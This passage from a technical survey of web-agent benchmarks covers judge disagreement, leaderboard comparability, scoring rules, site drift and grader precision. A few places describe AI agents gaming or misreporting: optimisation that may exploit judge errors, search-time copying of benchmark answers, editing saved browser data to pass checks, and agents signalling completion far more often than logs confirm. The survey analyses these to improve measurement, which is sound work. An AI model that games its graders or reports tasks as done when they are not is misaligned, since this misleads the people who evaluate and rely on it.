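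| Agent | Reported | Score | Who or what judged the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | April 2025 | 61.3% | People |
| Yutori Navigator n1 | November 2025 | 78.7% | People |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 92.8% | Not stated |
| Browser Use Cloud | Spring 2026 | 97% | Browser Use's own LLM judge |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | May 2026 | 97.3% | People |
| Hark Handoff | August 2026 | 97.67% | People |

Hark leads Yutori by one task, 293 to 292, and the two agents may not have attempted exactly the same tasks. Hark's 95.04% on medium tasks matches 134 out of 141, but no whole number out of the original 143 gives that percentage, which suggests that the maintainers had changed the set again. A third agent, Blink, has a reported perfect score after a review by Careerflow.

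Careerflow charges $3,500 per full set of runs for the human review that the leaderboard requires, and donates part of the fee to the research group behind the benchmark. Its page lists an agent using GPT-5.4 at only 57.3%. That agent's scores by difficulty are identical to those that Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026) gives for an August 2025 agent from the same company, so the row is probably mislabelled.

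In its announcement, Hark compares its score with 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 84.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The GPT-5.4 figure matches the one OpenAI published, so this comparison did not test all three agents under the same judge.

### The same agent under different judges

Yutori published both human and WebJudge verdicts for its first Navigator (*Introducing Navigator*, 2025). Steel.dev lists both scores for Navigator and three competitors.

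| Agent | People | WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 |

Claude 4.0 scores six points higher than Claude 4.5 when people judge the runs but almost 12 points lower when WebJudge does, so no fixed correction can convert one set of scores into the other.

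Human reviewers can also score an agent differently than the company that built it. Yutori (2026) first measured 94.5% for Navigator n1.5, and the outside review raised this to 97.3%. The difference is about eight tasks, which is eight times Hark's lead.

Results reported under the name "WebJudge" can also come from different methods. The official rules call for o4-mini, but *FocusMem* runs the judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro, fails any run that has not explicitly stopped within 15 steps and leaves out tasks on inaccessible sites. On Operator's runs, changing only the judge's model from o4-mini to GPT-4o raised the judged success rate from 58.3% to 71.8%. Rosset and colleagues found a similar gap between two judges on the same GPT-5 runs, with a success rate of 62.0% under the benchmark's own judge and 48.6% under the Universal Verifier.

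Browser Use has a reasonable objection to WebJudge. The Browser Use agent now writes Python to extract data from a page's HTML, so it may collect a thousand products that never appear in a screenshot, and a judge that looks only at screenshots would treat them as invented. Müller therefore built a judge on Anthropic's software for agents. He says he aligned it with human verdicts but gives no agreement rate.

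Browser Use also used the same judge to develop the agent, having Claude Code repeatedly modify it, test it and keep the better versions. This process can favour changes that exploit the judge's mistakes as well as changes that help users. Müller used separate validation tasks and rejected changes that suited only one task, but neither step would reveal a mistake that the judge makes on all kinds of tasks. Browser Use published its results and verdicts, so others can look for such mistakes. Müller points out that OpenAI published neither its judge nor its task-level results for GPT-5.4.

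The same judge model, given the same records, can produce different gaps between agents when the question changes. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, used stored runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model from other benchmarks. Claude led by 8.33 points when they asked the judge whether each run had probably succeeded, but by only 1.33 when they asked whether the record supported success. When the judge could also mark runs as unresolved, it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. Claude's lead therefore shrank largely because evidence was incomplete, with no increase in demonstrated failures.

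Network records could supply some of the missing evidence. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces NavEval, a judge that also uses the requests a page sends, which can reveal whether a filter took effect. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 97.0% of runs by three of the original agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval also used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may not explain all of the improvement. Those agents completed only about 30% of the tasks, so it is unclear how well NavEval would find the few failures of an agent that completes 97%.

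### What remains measurable near 100%

As on WebVoyager, judging errors can now reverse the order of the best agents. A score of 97% means that nine of the 300 runs were judged failures, while a judge with WebJudge's 2025 error rate would misjudge about 43. Chance can also reverse the order, since the standard error of a 97% score on 300 independent tasks is about one percentage point, three times Hark's lead over Yutori.

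Large gaps are still measurable, and human labels on a sample can make the estimate more reliable. Wang and colleagues label both agents' runs on 50 randomly chosen tasks and combine these labels with a judge's verdicts on all the tasks:

estimated gap = Ȳₛ + β(Z̄ − Z̄ₛ)

Ȳₛ is the gap people found on the 50 tasks, Z̄ₛ is the judge's gap on the same tasks, and Z̄ is the judge's gap on the full set. The weight β reflects how closely the judge's task-by-task differences track people's. Suppose people find a gap of 6 points on the sample, the judge's gap is 10 there and 7 on the full set, and β is 0.5. The estimate is 6 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 4.5 points. The sample seems to have favoured one agent, and the formula corrects for part of that. If the judge inflates the gap by the same amount on both sets, the inflation cancels. For the four systems that Wang and colleagues tested, this estimate had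 smaller errors than the 50 human comparisons alone.

Calibrating each agent's score separately can make the estimated gap between agents less accurate. In one test, the judge's scores were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude, so the estimated gap was off by only 0.67. After calibration, both scores were closer to the truth, but Qwen's was 1.52 too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high, so the error in the gap grew to 6.89.

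Sampling helps much less at the top of the leaderboard. Among 50 tasks, an agent with a 97% success rate would be expected to fail only one or two. Checking only some of the passed runs is weak evidence, because even if reviewers found no false positives in 100 runs, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, as large as the agent's reported failure rate. People would have to review every run, which is feasible for 300 tasks, and settle the disputed verdicts one by one.

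Browser Use lists all nine tasks it failed and calls two of them, making a meme with a frog and solving a chess puzzle, impossible for any browser agent. Blink's perfect score implies that it completed both, that the maintainers had replaced them, or that Blink's reviewers were lenient. Task-by-task results with the dates of the task set would show which.

Efficiency can still distinguish agents that complete nearly every task. Xue and colleagues divide the number of steps an agent takes on each successful task by the number the human annotator needed, then average the ratios. Operator's average was 2.6, and some of its runs took up to 44 minutes.

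The maintainers plan to revise the simple tasks once scores saturate. Browser Use has moved to its own test of 180 live tasks, where a judge scores each run from 0 to 100 using a weighted rubric. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first in the October 2026 results, published in Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), with a score of 81.3 at $1.92 per task. Browser Use's own fast model scores 72.9 at $0.11 per task. The company ran its model in different agent software from the others, which may explain part of the price difference.

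## AssistantBench and CAP: open-web questions whose answers can change

The 214 questions in *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) can lead an agent anywhere on the web, and each has a stored answer, unlike the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which each name a website and have no reference answer. AssistantBench scores text answers by how many words they share with the stored answer, which works only while the stored answer stays correct. CAP, a benchmark from August 2026, stores no answers and checks what the agent reports against the pages the agent cites.

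### Questions with answers that should last

Yoran and colleagues asked people they knew for questions that had recently taken several minutes to answer online. They received 128 and rejected 56. Some of the rejected questions, such as where to find the cheapest ticket to *The Lion King* in New York that night, had answers that would soon change. Others, such as which venues in Barcelona have Gaudí statues and free entry, had too many answers. One question asked for the nearest outlet centre with as many as possible of four shops, and was changed to ask which outlets in Ontario have all four. Crowdworkers then wrote variations on the accepted questions, and specialists in fields such as biology and law added about 40 from their own work.

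Of the questions people submitted, 44% were rejected, including the kind for which a live browser is most useful. A model can't know tonight's ticket prices from its training, but it might remember which of an actor's films has the highest rating. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2 out of 100 without any web access, while two web agents built on the same model, SeeAct and SeePlanAct, scored 4.1 and 11.1. This is partly because a wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one. GPT-4 Turbo answered almost 90% of the questions and SeePlanAct only 36%, although SeePlanAct averaged higher on the questions it answered (30.9 against 24.8). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested 12 newer models, but on only 33 questions, so one question can move a score by three points.

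Even the accepted answers can go out of date. About 93 of the 214 questions contain a date that fixes the answer, such as which Vanguard fund grew most between 2013 and 2023. Another 33 should keep their answers for several years. Yoran and colleagues expected the answers to the remaining 88 to stay the same for about a year, and more than two years have passed. Even when an answer hasn't changed, an agent may no longer be able to reach it. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) attributed five of the 23 failed AssistantBench runs they audited to broken tasks.

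### A correct answer that scores 0.50

AssistantBench scores text with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the agent's answer + words in the reference)

Yoran and colleagues gave contributors this sample question: which restaurants within two blocks of Washington Square Park have vegetarian mains for under $15? The reference answer is "Spicy Moon and Saigon Shack". The table shows the scores for three possible replies, treated as plain text. Burger Barn is an invented wrong answer.

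| Agent's answer | Words | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy Moon and Saigon Shack | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Spicy Moon and Burger Barn | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Both Saigon Shack and Spicy Moon have vegetarian mains under $15 near Washington Square Park | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |

The full sentence is correct, yet it scores lower than the reply with a wrong restaurant. Word order doesn't affect the score. The sentence loses points only for its ten extra words, so an agent that gives bare names has an advantage. The evaluator can also compare answers as lists of names. If the agent gave its answer as a list, the half-wrong reply's score would drop to 0.50.

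Numerical answers also earn partial credit. The score is 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller), with a minimum of zero, so an agent that reports a $2 million flat as costing $4 million gets 0.70. The average score is therefore not a success rate. The best system using GPT-4 Turbo, which answered from the model's memory when SeePlanAct gave no answer, scored 25.2 but matched the reference exactly on 9.9% of questions.

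### CAP: checking answers against current pages

*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 420 tasks on 108 live websites, with an average of three sites per task. The tasks are designed so that what the agent finds on one site determines what it does on the next. In one example, the agent checks Saturday's weather and air quality. If the chance of rain is above 30% or the air quality index is above 50, it must find oven recipes; otherwise, it must find barbecue recipes. The correct answer can change every week, so a stored answer could be out of date by the time the agent is tested.

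A browser agent first catalogued each website's functions, and a language model combined them into tasks. People screened the proposals and tried every finished task on the live sites. To help tasks stay valid longer, the instructions for writing them recommend using "next weekend" rather than a fixed date, and asking for five models with more than 10,000 downloads rather than the single most downloaded one. Agents must report the figures they relied on, with links.

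For each task, a language model also writes a Python program containing a tree of criteria. The criteria at the ends of the branches have yes-or-no results. An LLM judge extracts the relevant claim from the agent's answer, and then either code checks it (is the view count above 100,000?) or the judge opens the cited page to see whether it supports the claim. The program combines the results as follows:

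- If any critical criterion in a branch fails, the branch scores 0.
- If all the critical ones pass, the branch scores the average of its non-critical criteria, or 1 if it has none.

### From IMDb to YouTube

In one task, the user is writing a film script about AI ethics and wants source material from five sites.

1. On IMDb, find five science fiction films about artificial intelligence or dystopia rated above 7.5.
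2. On Letterboxd, find out which narrative techniques reviewers of those films discuss.
3. On Goodreads, find three related books.
4. On Semantic Scholar, find five papers on AI ethics or machine consciousness with more than 100 citations.
5. On YouTube, find an analysis video for each of two of the films, longer than 15 minutes and with more than 100,000 views.

Suppose an agent does all this correctly, except that one video lasts only 12 minutes. Video length is a critical criterion, so the YouTube branch scores 0. If all five branches are non-critical, as the instructions for writing these programs recommend, the task scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8 for partial completion. It still counts as a failure in the success rate, which requires every criterion to pass.

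The Semantic Scholar branch has a critical criterion for sorting the papers by citation count. But the judge sees only the answer and the cited pages, not a record of the agent's clicks, so it can't tell whether the agent sorted a list or found five highly cited papers through Google. Xu and colleagues argue that shortcuts fail because every claim needs a supporting page and each step depends on earlier ones. Requiring supporting pages catches invented answers, but an agent that reaches the right pages by another route can still meet the requirement. This branch doesn't depend on earlier steps, because the task description gives the search terms for the papers and the agent needs nothing from IMDb to use them.

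### Scores below 10% for agents

Xu and colleagues tested eight agents on 198 tasks. Twelve computer science graduate students provided a human baseline and had an hour per task. The table shows the students and four of the agents. "Action" is the share of criteria passed for operating complex controls, and "perception" is the share passed for interpreting visual content.

| | Success rate | Partial completion | Action | Perception |
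|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Students | 10.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |

The agents' success rates differ little, with Manus leading Comet by about four tasks. Several team members worked or interned at FellouAI, which makes Fellou.

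The students' results cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' conclusion that perception is the main bottleneck. The students passed only 34% of the perception criteria, though they could presumably read charts and recognise a paused video. Xu and colleagues found that most of the students' failures came from omitting one required detail, and agents may lose many perception points in the same way. Length may also matter, because a long answer is more likely to contain every required detail. Comet's output averaged 104,000 tokens and the students' 71,000, while the other agents with recorded lengths averaged 3,000 to 8,000. The students took 16 minutes per task, so they must have pasted in most of their text.

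The judge agreed with a human grader on 96 of 100 verdicts, but the human grader rejected four of the 17 answers the judge passed. If the same proportion of Manus's successes were wrongly passed, its true success rate would be about 6%. Scores also depend on the judging model. The students' partial completion was 35.0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 25.9% with GLM, although Comet scored higher than the students with all five models tested.

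Changes to websites can still affect the scores. Xu and colleagues aimed to write and test each task within about a week, but they ran the commercial agents in late 2025 and list an agent using DeepSeek V4, a model from 2026. The judge opens the cited pages when it scores an answer, so a correct answer can fail if a page has changed since the run. Researchers can reliably re-score a stored WebArena Verified run, but they can't do the same for an old CAP answer unless the tester saved the cited pages.

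### Removing old questions or generating new ones

WebWalkerQA, published in early 2025, has 680 questions that an agent answers by browsing from a given starting page. In 2026, *Web$hell* removed every question whose page was inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the reference answer. This left 420, so 38% of the benchmark had become unusable in less than two years.

Removing these questions prevents false negatives, but it leaves a test weighted towards pages that people rarely update. The set will probably shrink again, and teams would then have different versions, as happened with WebVoyager.

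Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See and Remember*, generate new questions instead. Their program crawls 1,000 websites, including those of universities, conferences and games, and selects pages up to four levels deep. It generates questions that take one or two pages to answer, and GPT-4o checks that the answers follow from those pages. They generated EverWebQA, a set of 680 questions, on November 25, 2025, and ran their experiments on it the same day. Their agent's average success rate was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for WebWalker, an earlier agent.

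That comparison is fair because both agents faced the same questions on current pages. Scores from different editions would be harder to compare, since an agent scoring 0.70 next year might be better or might have had easier questions. Someone would have to run the older agent on the new edition to find out. The automatic check can also miss ambiguous questions, because a question can follow from the selected page even if another page on the site gives a different answer.

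### Evidence that appears only after filtering

A page can be online and unchanged but still not display the evidence. According to *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the difficult part is getting a specialised database to display the answer. One of its 100 tasks concerns snakes from India that the zoologist George Boulenger described in 1890. The agent has to find the Reptile Database, whose home page doesn't show this information. It then has to search with the author set to Boulenger, the year to 1890 and the distribution to India, and open the species pages.

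Li and colleagues define the problem as one in which the evidence is missing from a website's default view but is contained in the combined views that the agent produces by changing the site's settings. The agent may need what it sees in one view to choose the next setting, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. On a US database of consumer complaints, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for "medical bills OR doctors" instead of "medical OR doctor". It got 2,311 complaints instead of 585, completed the rest of the analysis on the wrong set, and scored zero.

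A page's address therefore identifies the evidence only if the settings are recorded too. Some sites write the settings into the address, while others keep them only in the open page. A tester who stores just the address may later find the default view, so the record also needs a screenshot, the accessibility tree or the network trace. CAP's judge could likewise open a cited link and get an unfiltered list.

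SGR-Bench answers are tables, which Li and colleagues score by field and by row. If the reference has four rows of five fields and the agent gets one field wrong in every row, its field-level F1 is 16/20, or 0.80, but its row-level F1 is zero. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, scored 66.2% by field and 43.4% by row. Among 156 failed runs, the most common cause of failure was searching the wrong part of a source (37.2%), followed by applying the wrong criterion or definition (27.6%). Only 10.3% failed when the agent assembled the final answer.

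These results are limited evidence about web agents, because the eight systems whose runs Li and colleagues audited had no browser in which to click a filter. They could search, fetch pages and read PDFs, but they presumably had to set filters by editing URLs or querying an API. An agent that can use the database's own search form might do better.

### Finding the benchmark's own answers

Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers. An agent with a search engine may then find the answers during a test by searching for a distinctive phrase from the question. Dong and colleagues call this search-time contamination. It can affect even a model that did not see the benchmark in training.

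Even a small leak of answers could matter. Suppose an agent can answer 60% of the questions by itself and finds published answers to a random 5% of the full set. It would have answered three-fifths of that 5% correctly anyway, so its score rises by two points, to 62%. Leading agents' scores often differ by less than that.

There is little evidence on how often agents copy reference answers from web pages. *Web$hell* blocked pages containing those answers but did not report how its scores would have differed without the block. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs, all marked as failures by the benchmarks, so their sample could not include a run that passed by copying. Testers could measure the problem by running the same agents with and without such a block, and by searching the network traces for pages that contain the answers.

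Blocking known pages takes little effort, but it misses copies on other sites and does nothing about answers that a model memorised in training. On self-hosted sites, testers can allow only the addresses that a task needs. An open-web benchmark can't do this without removing much of the searching it is meant to test. CAP's makers instead keep 228 of the 420 tasks private and score submissions on those tasks themselves.

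Time stamps let testers see when each answer was last correct and decide which to recheck, but they don't stop an agent from finding the answers. If an answer has since changed and an agent gives the old one, the time stamp can help expose copying, though an outdated web page could cause the same mistake.

EverWebQA generates its questions on the day of the test, which leaves no time for anyone to publish the answers first. CAP's changing answers give weaker protection that varies by task. Last month's weather won't help an agent choose recipes for this Saturday, but a leaked list of five acclaimed films about artificial intelligence could still pass years later.

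## TimeWarp and related test sites: changing web pages on purpose

Site drift can lower an agent's score on live websites, but it's hard to measure by how much. Testing the same agent before and after a redesign doesn't isolate the effect, because the content usually changes along with the layout. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores old pages, but an agent that follows a link to an unsaved page gets an error. Several newer benchmarks instead use purpose-built sites, where testers can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

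### One question on six versions of a site

*TimeWarp*, which Md Farhan Ishmam and Kenneth Marino built at the University of Utah in 2026, has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five versions imitate designs from different periods between about 2000 and 2025, and the sixth is a plain layout. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks.

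The encyclopedia's 2001 version has no table of contents and puts the search box at the bottom of the page. Its search effectively works only with an article's exact title. On the 2024 news site, the agent must click an icon before typing a search. The 2025 shop has pop-up advertisements.

Code checks the answers for 229 of the 231 goals, and GPT-5.1 judges the other two, which are subjective. The rules resemble WebArena's but close some of its loopholes. For example, "10" no longer matches part of "100", and "thirteen" counts as 13. After a purchase, the shop displays a confirmation code that depends on the product and option, and the agent has to report it. A text comparison can therefore confirm the purchase without a database query. However, an agent that also bought something else could pass by reporting only the right code.

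The code agreed with GPT-5.1's verdicts on 99.87% of a set of runs by GPT-5. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5 had received a plan and the expected answer for each task, and GPT-5.1 passed 98.57% of its runs. A check that passed every run would have agreed almost as often. Ishmam and Marino provide better evidence by testing each check on correct answers in several wordings and on near misses that it had to reject.

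### How much the redesigns mattered

The table shows success rates in percent for two small open models: Qwen-3 VL 8B, which accepts images, and Qwen-3 4B, which doesn't. Version 1 is the oldest design, version 5 is the newest, and version 6 is the plain one.

| Agent | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
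| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

Qwen-3 VL's scores differ by 8 points between its best and worst site versions with the accessibility tree, and by almost 19 with numbered screenshots. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying structure. The pattern is much weaker for Gemma-3 12B, whose scores differ by 6.5 points with the tree and 7.4 with numbered screenshots.

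Training Qwen-3 4B only on version 1 roughly halved its score on version 5. Training it on five versions raised its scores on every version, including version 6, which was not used in training. But that training also used about five times as many examples, so variety may explain only part of the gain.

The identical human scores suggest that the old designs make the tasks no harder for people, but participants did not attempt every task on all six versions. They first attempted each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated on all six only the tasks they had failed and some that the researchers considered challenging. The scores therefore depend on the assumption that the remaining tasks were equally solvable on every version.

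Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent achieves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. It was 75% for Qwen-3 4B without extra training, and they attribute the flips to the versions. Luck could produce a similar figure. If every goal had a 20% chance of success on every version, the expected flip rate would be

1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.74

If some goals are harder than others, they would flip less often by chance, so some of the 75% may be a real effect. Running the agent six times on one version would show how much, because any flips there would be due to chance.

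None of the tested agents used a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a redesign would hurt the agents that now score above 90% on Online-Mind2Web. Old designs are also an imperfect stand-in for future ones, which may differ from today's in other ways.

### Adding faults between the browser and the site

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests agents on pages that load unreliably, unlike TimeWarp's. It routes the browser's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and responses, and the proxy replaces some responses with faults. This method works on live sites as well as copies and requires no changes to the benchmark's code.

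A "network error" was a ten-second delay followed by an error page, and a "server error" was code 500, the standard code for a failure on the website's side. A person would probably reload the page, and in a second set of runs Kara and colleagues told the agents to do the same. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
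|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

All the agents used GPT-4o, but each benchmark had a different agent, so the rows don't show which websites are most fragile. On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent quickly reported that the task was impossible. The 3.7% success rate is about 24 of 660 tasks, and some of those could be WebArena's impossible tasks, which an agent can pass by giving up.

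WebVoyager's agent goes to Google when a page fails. This often helped with server errors, but it was useless when the whole network seemed to be down. Telling the agent to reload instead restored almost its entire score, so the drop from 42% to 2% was due more to a missing instruction than to an inability to recover. (The paper's table implies a gain of 11 points for WebVoyager under server errors, but its text gives 0.25.) The instruction did little on REAL, where the number of successful tasks under network errors went from five to four.

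Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up to REAL's sites that offered free bitcoin and led to a different website. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks. GPT-4o is a model from 2024, and newer agents may handle both faults and scams better.

### Reading success from the page's own log

For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six Russian-language mock sites, including a hotel search and a railway ticket office. The pages directly log events such as "fare selected" or "item added to basket", whereas WebArena Verified has to infer such events from network requests.

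One task is to buy an economy train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. The log must contain seven events with the right details: choosing the departure city, the destination, the date, the train and the fare, adding the ticket to the basket, and paying successfully. An agent that picks the wrong fare scores zero, even if it meets the other six conditions.

The events can occur in any order. For quantities, the evaluator uses the last relevant event, so an agent that adds two items and then a third fails a task that asks for two. For most other conditions, one match anywhere in the log is enough, so an agent that chose the right date and then changed it to a wrong one could pass, unless a later event also included the date. Emelyanov and colleagues say they have not run an adversarial audit for false positives.

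In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and agent software tested, agents signalled that they had finished more often than the log confirmed success. The table gives results for five combinations as percentages of the 152 tasks.

| Model and agent software | Signalled finished | Confirmed by log | Finished but not confirmed | Confirmed but not signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenManus | 100.0 | 59.2 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
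| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenHands | 63.8 | 62.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, OpenManus | 100.0 | 82.2 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, OpenHands | 46.1 | 57.2 | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| Fara-1.5-9B, its own software | 57.2 | 63.8 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

Whether an agent signals completion seems to depend heavily on the software. Three of the four models that ran with OpenManus signalled completion on every task, and the fourth did so on 97.4%. An agent might also signal completion after telling the user that it had failed, so some of the 41% may not be false claims of success. Scoring GPT-5.6-luna by its own signals would still place OpenManus 36 points ahead of OpenHands, whereas scoring it by the log places OpenManus three points behind.

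WebPageBench can also change one control at a time, while TimeWarp changes the whole page. In one hotel task, the agent picks dates from a pop-up calendar. In copies of that task, the calendar is always visible or the agent has to type the dates. Every version produces the same events, so the instruction and the conditions don't change. Of the 152 tasks, 87 are copies with a changed control or colour scheme.

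Emelyanov and colleagues have not published separate scores for originals and copies, so it isn't yet clear whether a different calendar affects scores. For now, the copies mainly give some scenarios more weight. Eight hotel scenarios account for 45 tasks, or 30% of the total score.

### How far the replicas reach

Other test sites aim to cover more of the web.

| | REAL | WebForge | WebArena-Pro |
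|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 11 copies of popular services | A generated site for each task | 20 self-hosted applications |
| Tasks | 112 | 934 | 300 |
| Main check for actions | Data saved in the browser | A code displayed by the site | The application's database |

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) copies sites that people use every day. "Omnizon" imitates Amazon and "UDriver" imitates Uber, but prices and dates are fixed and there are no logins or CAPTCHAs. Testers can add delays or make the search for a driver fail by changing settings in the URL. In the first tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41.1% of the tasks using the standard agent, while people given up to three minutes per task completed 96.4%.

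REAL's sites save their data in the browser, and the evaluator compares the data before and after the run. An LLM judge grades written answers. Kara and colleagues used REAL's LLM evaluator for all their runs because they considered it more accurate than the fixed check of the saved data, but they give no error rates for either. An agent that can run JavaScript on the page might also be able to pass the fixed check by editing the saved data directly instead of doing the task.

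In *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents plan a task, build a small website for it, add pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, and then replay the solution in a browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the replay. A successful replay shows that the task can be solved, but not that its instruction is clear to someone who hasn't been given the solution.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on WebForge, with 75.9%, but only 59.2% without screenshots. This doesn't contradict TimeWarp's results, because TimeWarp replaced the page's text with screenshots, while WebForge gave the model both. WebForge's main experiments don't compare the same sites with and without pop-ups, so they don't show how much the added obstacles lower scores.

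WebArena-Pro has far fewer tasks than WebForge, but its applications are full software packages with their own databases. Kerboua and colleagues also gave agents dedicated actions for extracting information from audio and video, which earlier reproducible benchmarks left out. In an early summary, the best score was 37.0%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. Two newer models have since reached 62.3%, which suggests rapid progress if the conditions were similar.

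### From frozen copies to live sites

None of this shows that an agent that does well on a copy of a site will do well on the original. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) could test this directly, because one of its tracks uses live sites and the other uses frozen copies of some of them. It has 870 data-analysis tasks for 29 websites, such as finding health statistics, calculating an average and posting it on a forum.

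However, their results table covers only the live track. Browser Use with GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 22.2%, while six people with data-science experience averaged about 90%. Part of the live track may not be live, because two of the 29 websites are the shop and forum from WebArena.

To learn whether copies predict live results, someone would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both tracks. Hsu and colleagues say the copies were identical to the live sites when the human participants took the test. At that point, a gap between the tracks would probably have come from loading times, blocked visits or faults in the copies. If the gap were larger a year later, changes to the live sites would be a likely cause.

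There is also indirect evidence from Kara and colleagues, who delayed some of the pages' scripts by ten seconds. Scores fell on WebArena and REAL but not on WebVoyager's live sites. They point out that live pages load many more scripts, so delaying a few matters less. But the WebVoyager agent also used different browser-control software, which tolerated longer delays, so either difference could explain why its scores didn't fall.

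Agents may also rank differently on live sites than on copies. On REAL, Garg and colleagues measured 42.9% for Anthropic's computer-use agent and 7.1% for OpenAI's. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, human reviewers scored OpenAI's Operator five points higher than Claude. The tasks, agent software and possibly the model versions differed, so the reversal doesn't prove that REAL's copies are misleading, but it is a good reason not to choose an agent for live websites from its REAL score alone.

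## AgentRewardBench: testing the graders on recorded runs

An evaluator's error rate is unknown until someone else judges the same runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts judge 1,302 recorded runs on WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, WorkArena++ and AssistantBench. They then compared the experts' verdicts with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 LLM judges.

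### Three labels for each run

The runs cover 351 tasks and agents built on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama cannot process images, so it has no runs on VisualWebArena. For the 100 WebArena tasks, Lù and colleagues sampled up to eight for each combination of website and type of check, which gives rare checks more weight than they have among the full 812 tasks.

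Six people who do research on web agents labelled the runs. They had the goal, the screenshots, and the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and they could consult the accessibility tree or the site itself when the screenshots weren't enough. They answered three questions about each run:

- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for?
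- Did it repeat a series of actions without making progress, such as clicking a disabled button again and again?

A second annotator labelled only GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of them. GPT-4o succeeded in about 42% of those runs, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.78. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the two experts still differed on about one run in ten.

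### Precision and recall of a grader

An evaluator's precision is the share of the runs it passes that really succeeded, so false positives lower it. Its recall is the share of the successful runs that it passes, which false negatives reduce.

Lù and colleagues kept 196 runs for development and tested the evaluators on the other 1,106. The official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise LLM judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree of the last page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Those percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

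| Experts' label and evaluator's verdict | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success, passed | 165 | 245 |
| Success, rejected | 130 | 50 |
| Failure, passed | 32 | 106 |
| Failure, rejected | 779 | 705 |

The rules' precision is 165 / (165 + 32), or about 84%, and their recall is 165 / (165 + 130), or about 56%. The rules made 162 errors and the judge made 156, so neither is clearly more accurate. But the rules' errors were mostly false negatives, while the judge's were mostly false positives.

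Together, the two measures determine how far a reported success rate is from the real one:

reported rate = real rate × recall / precision

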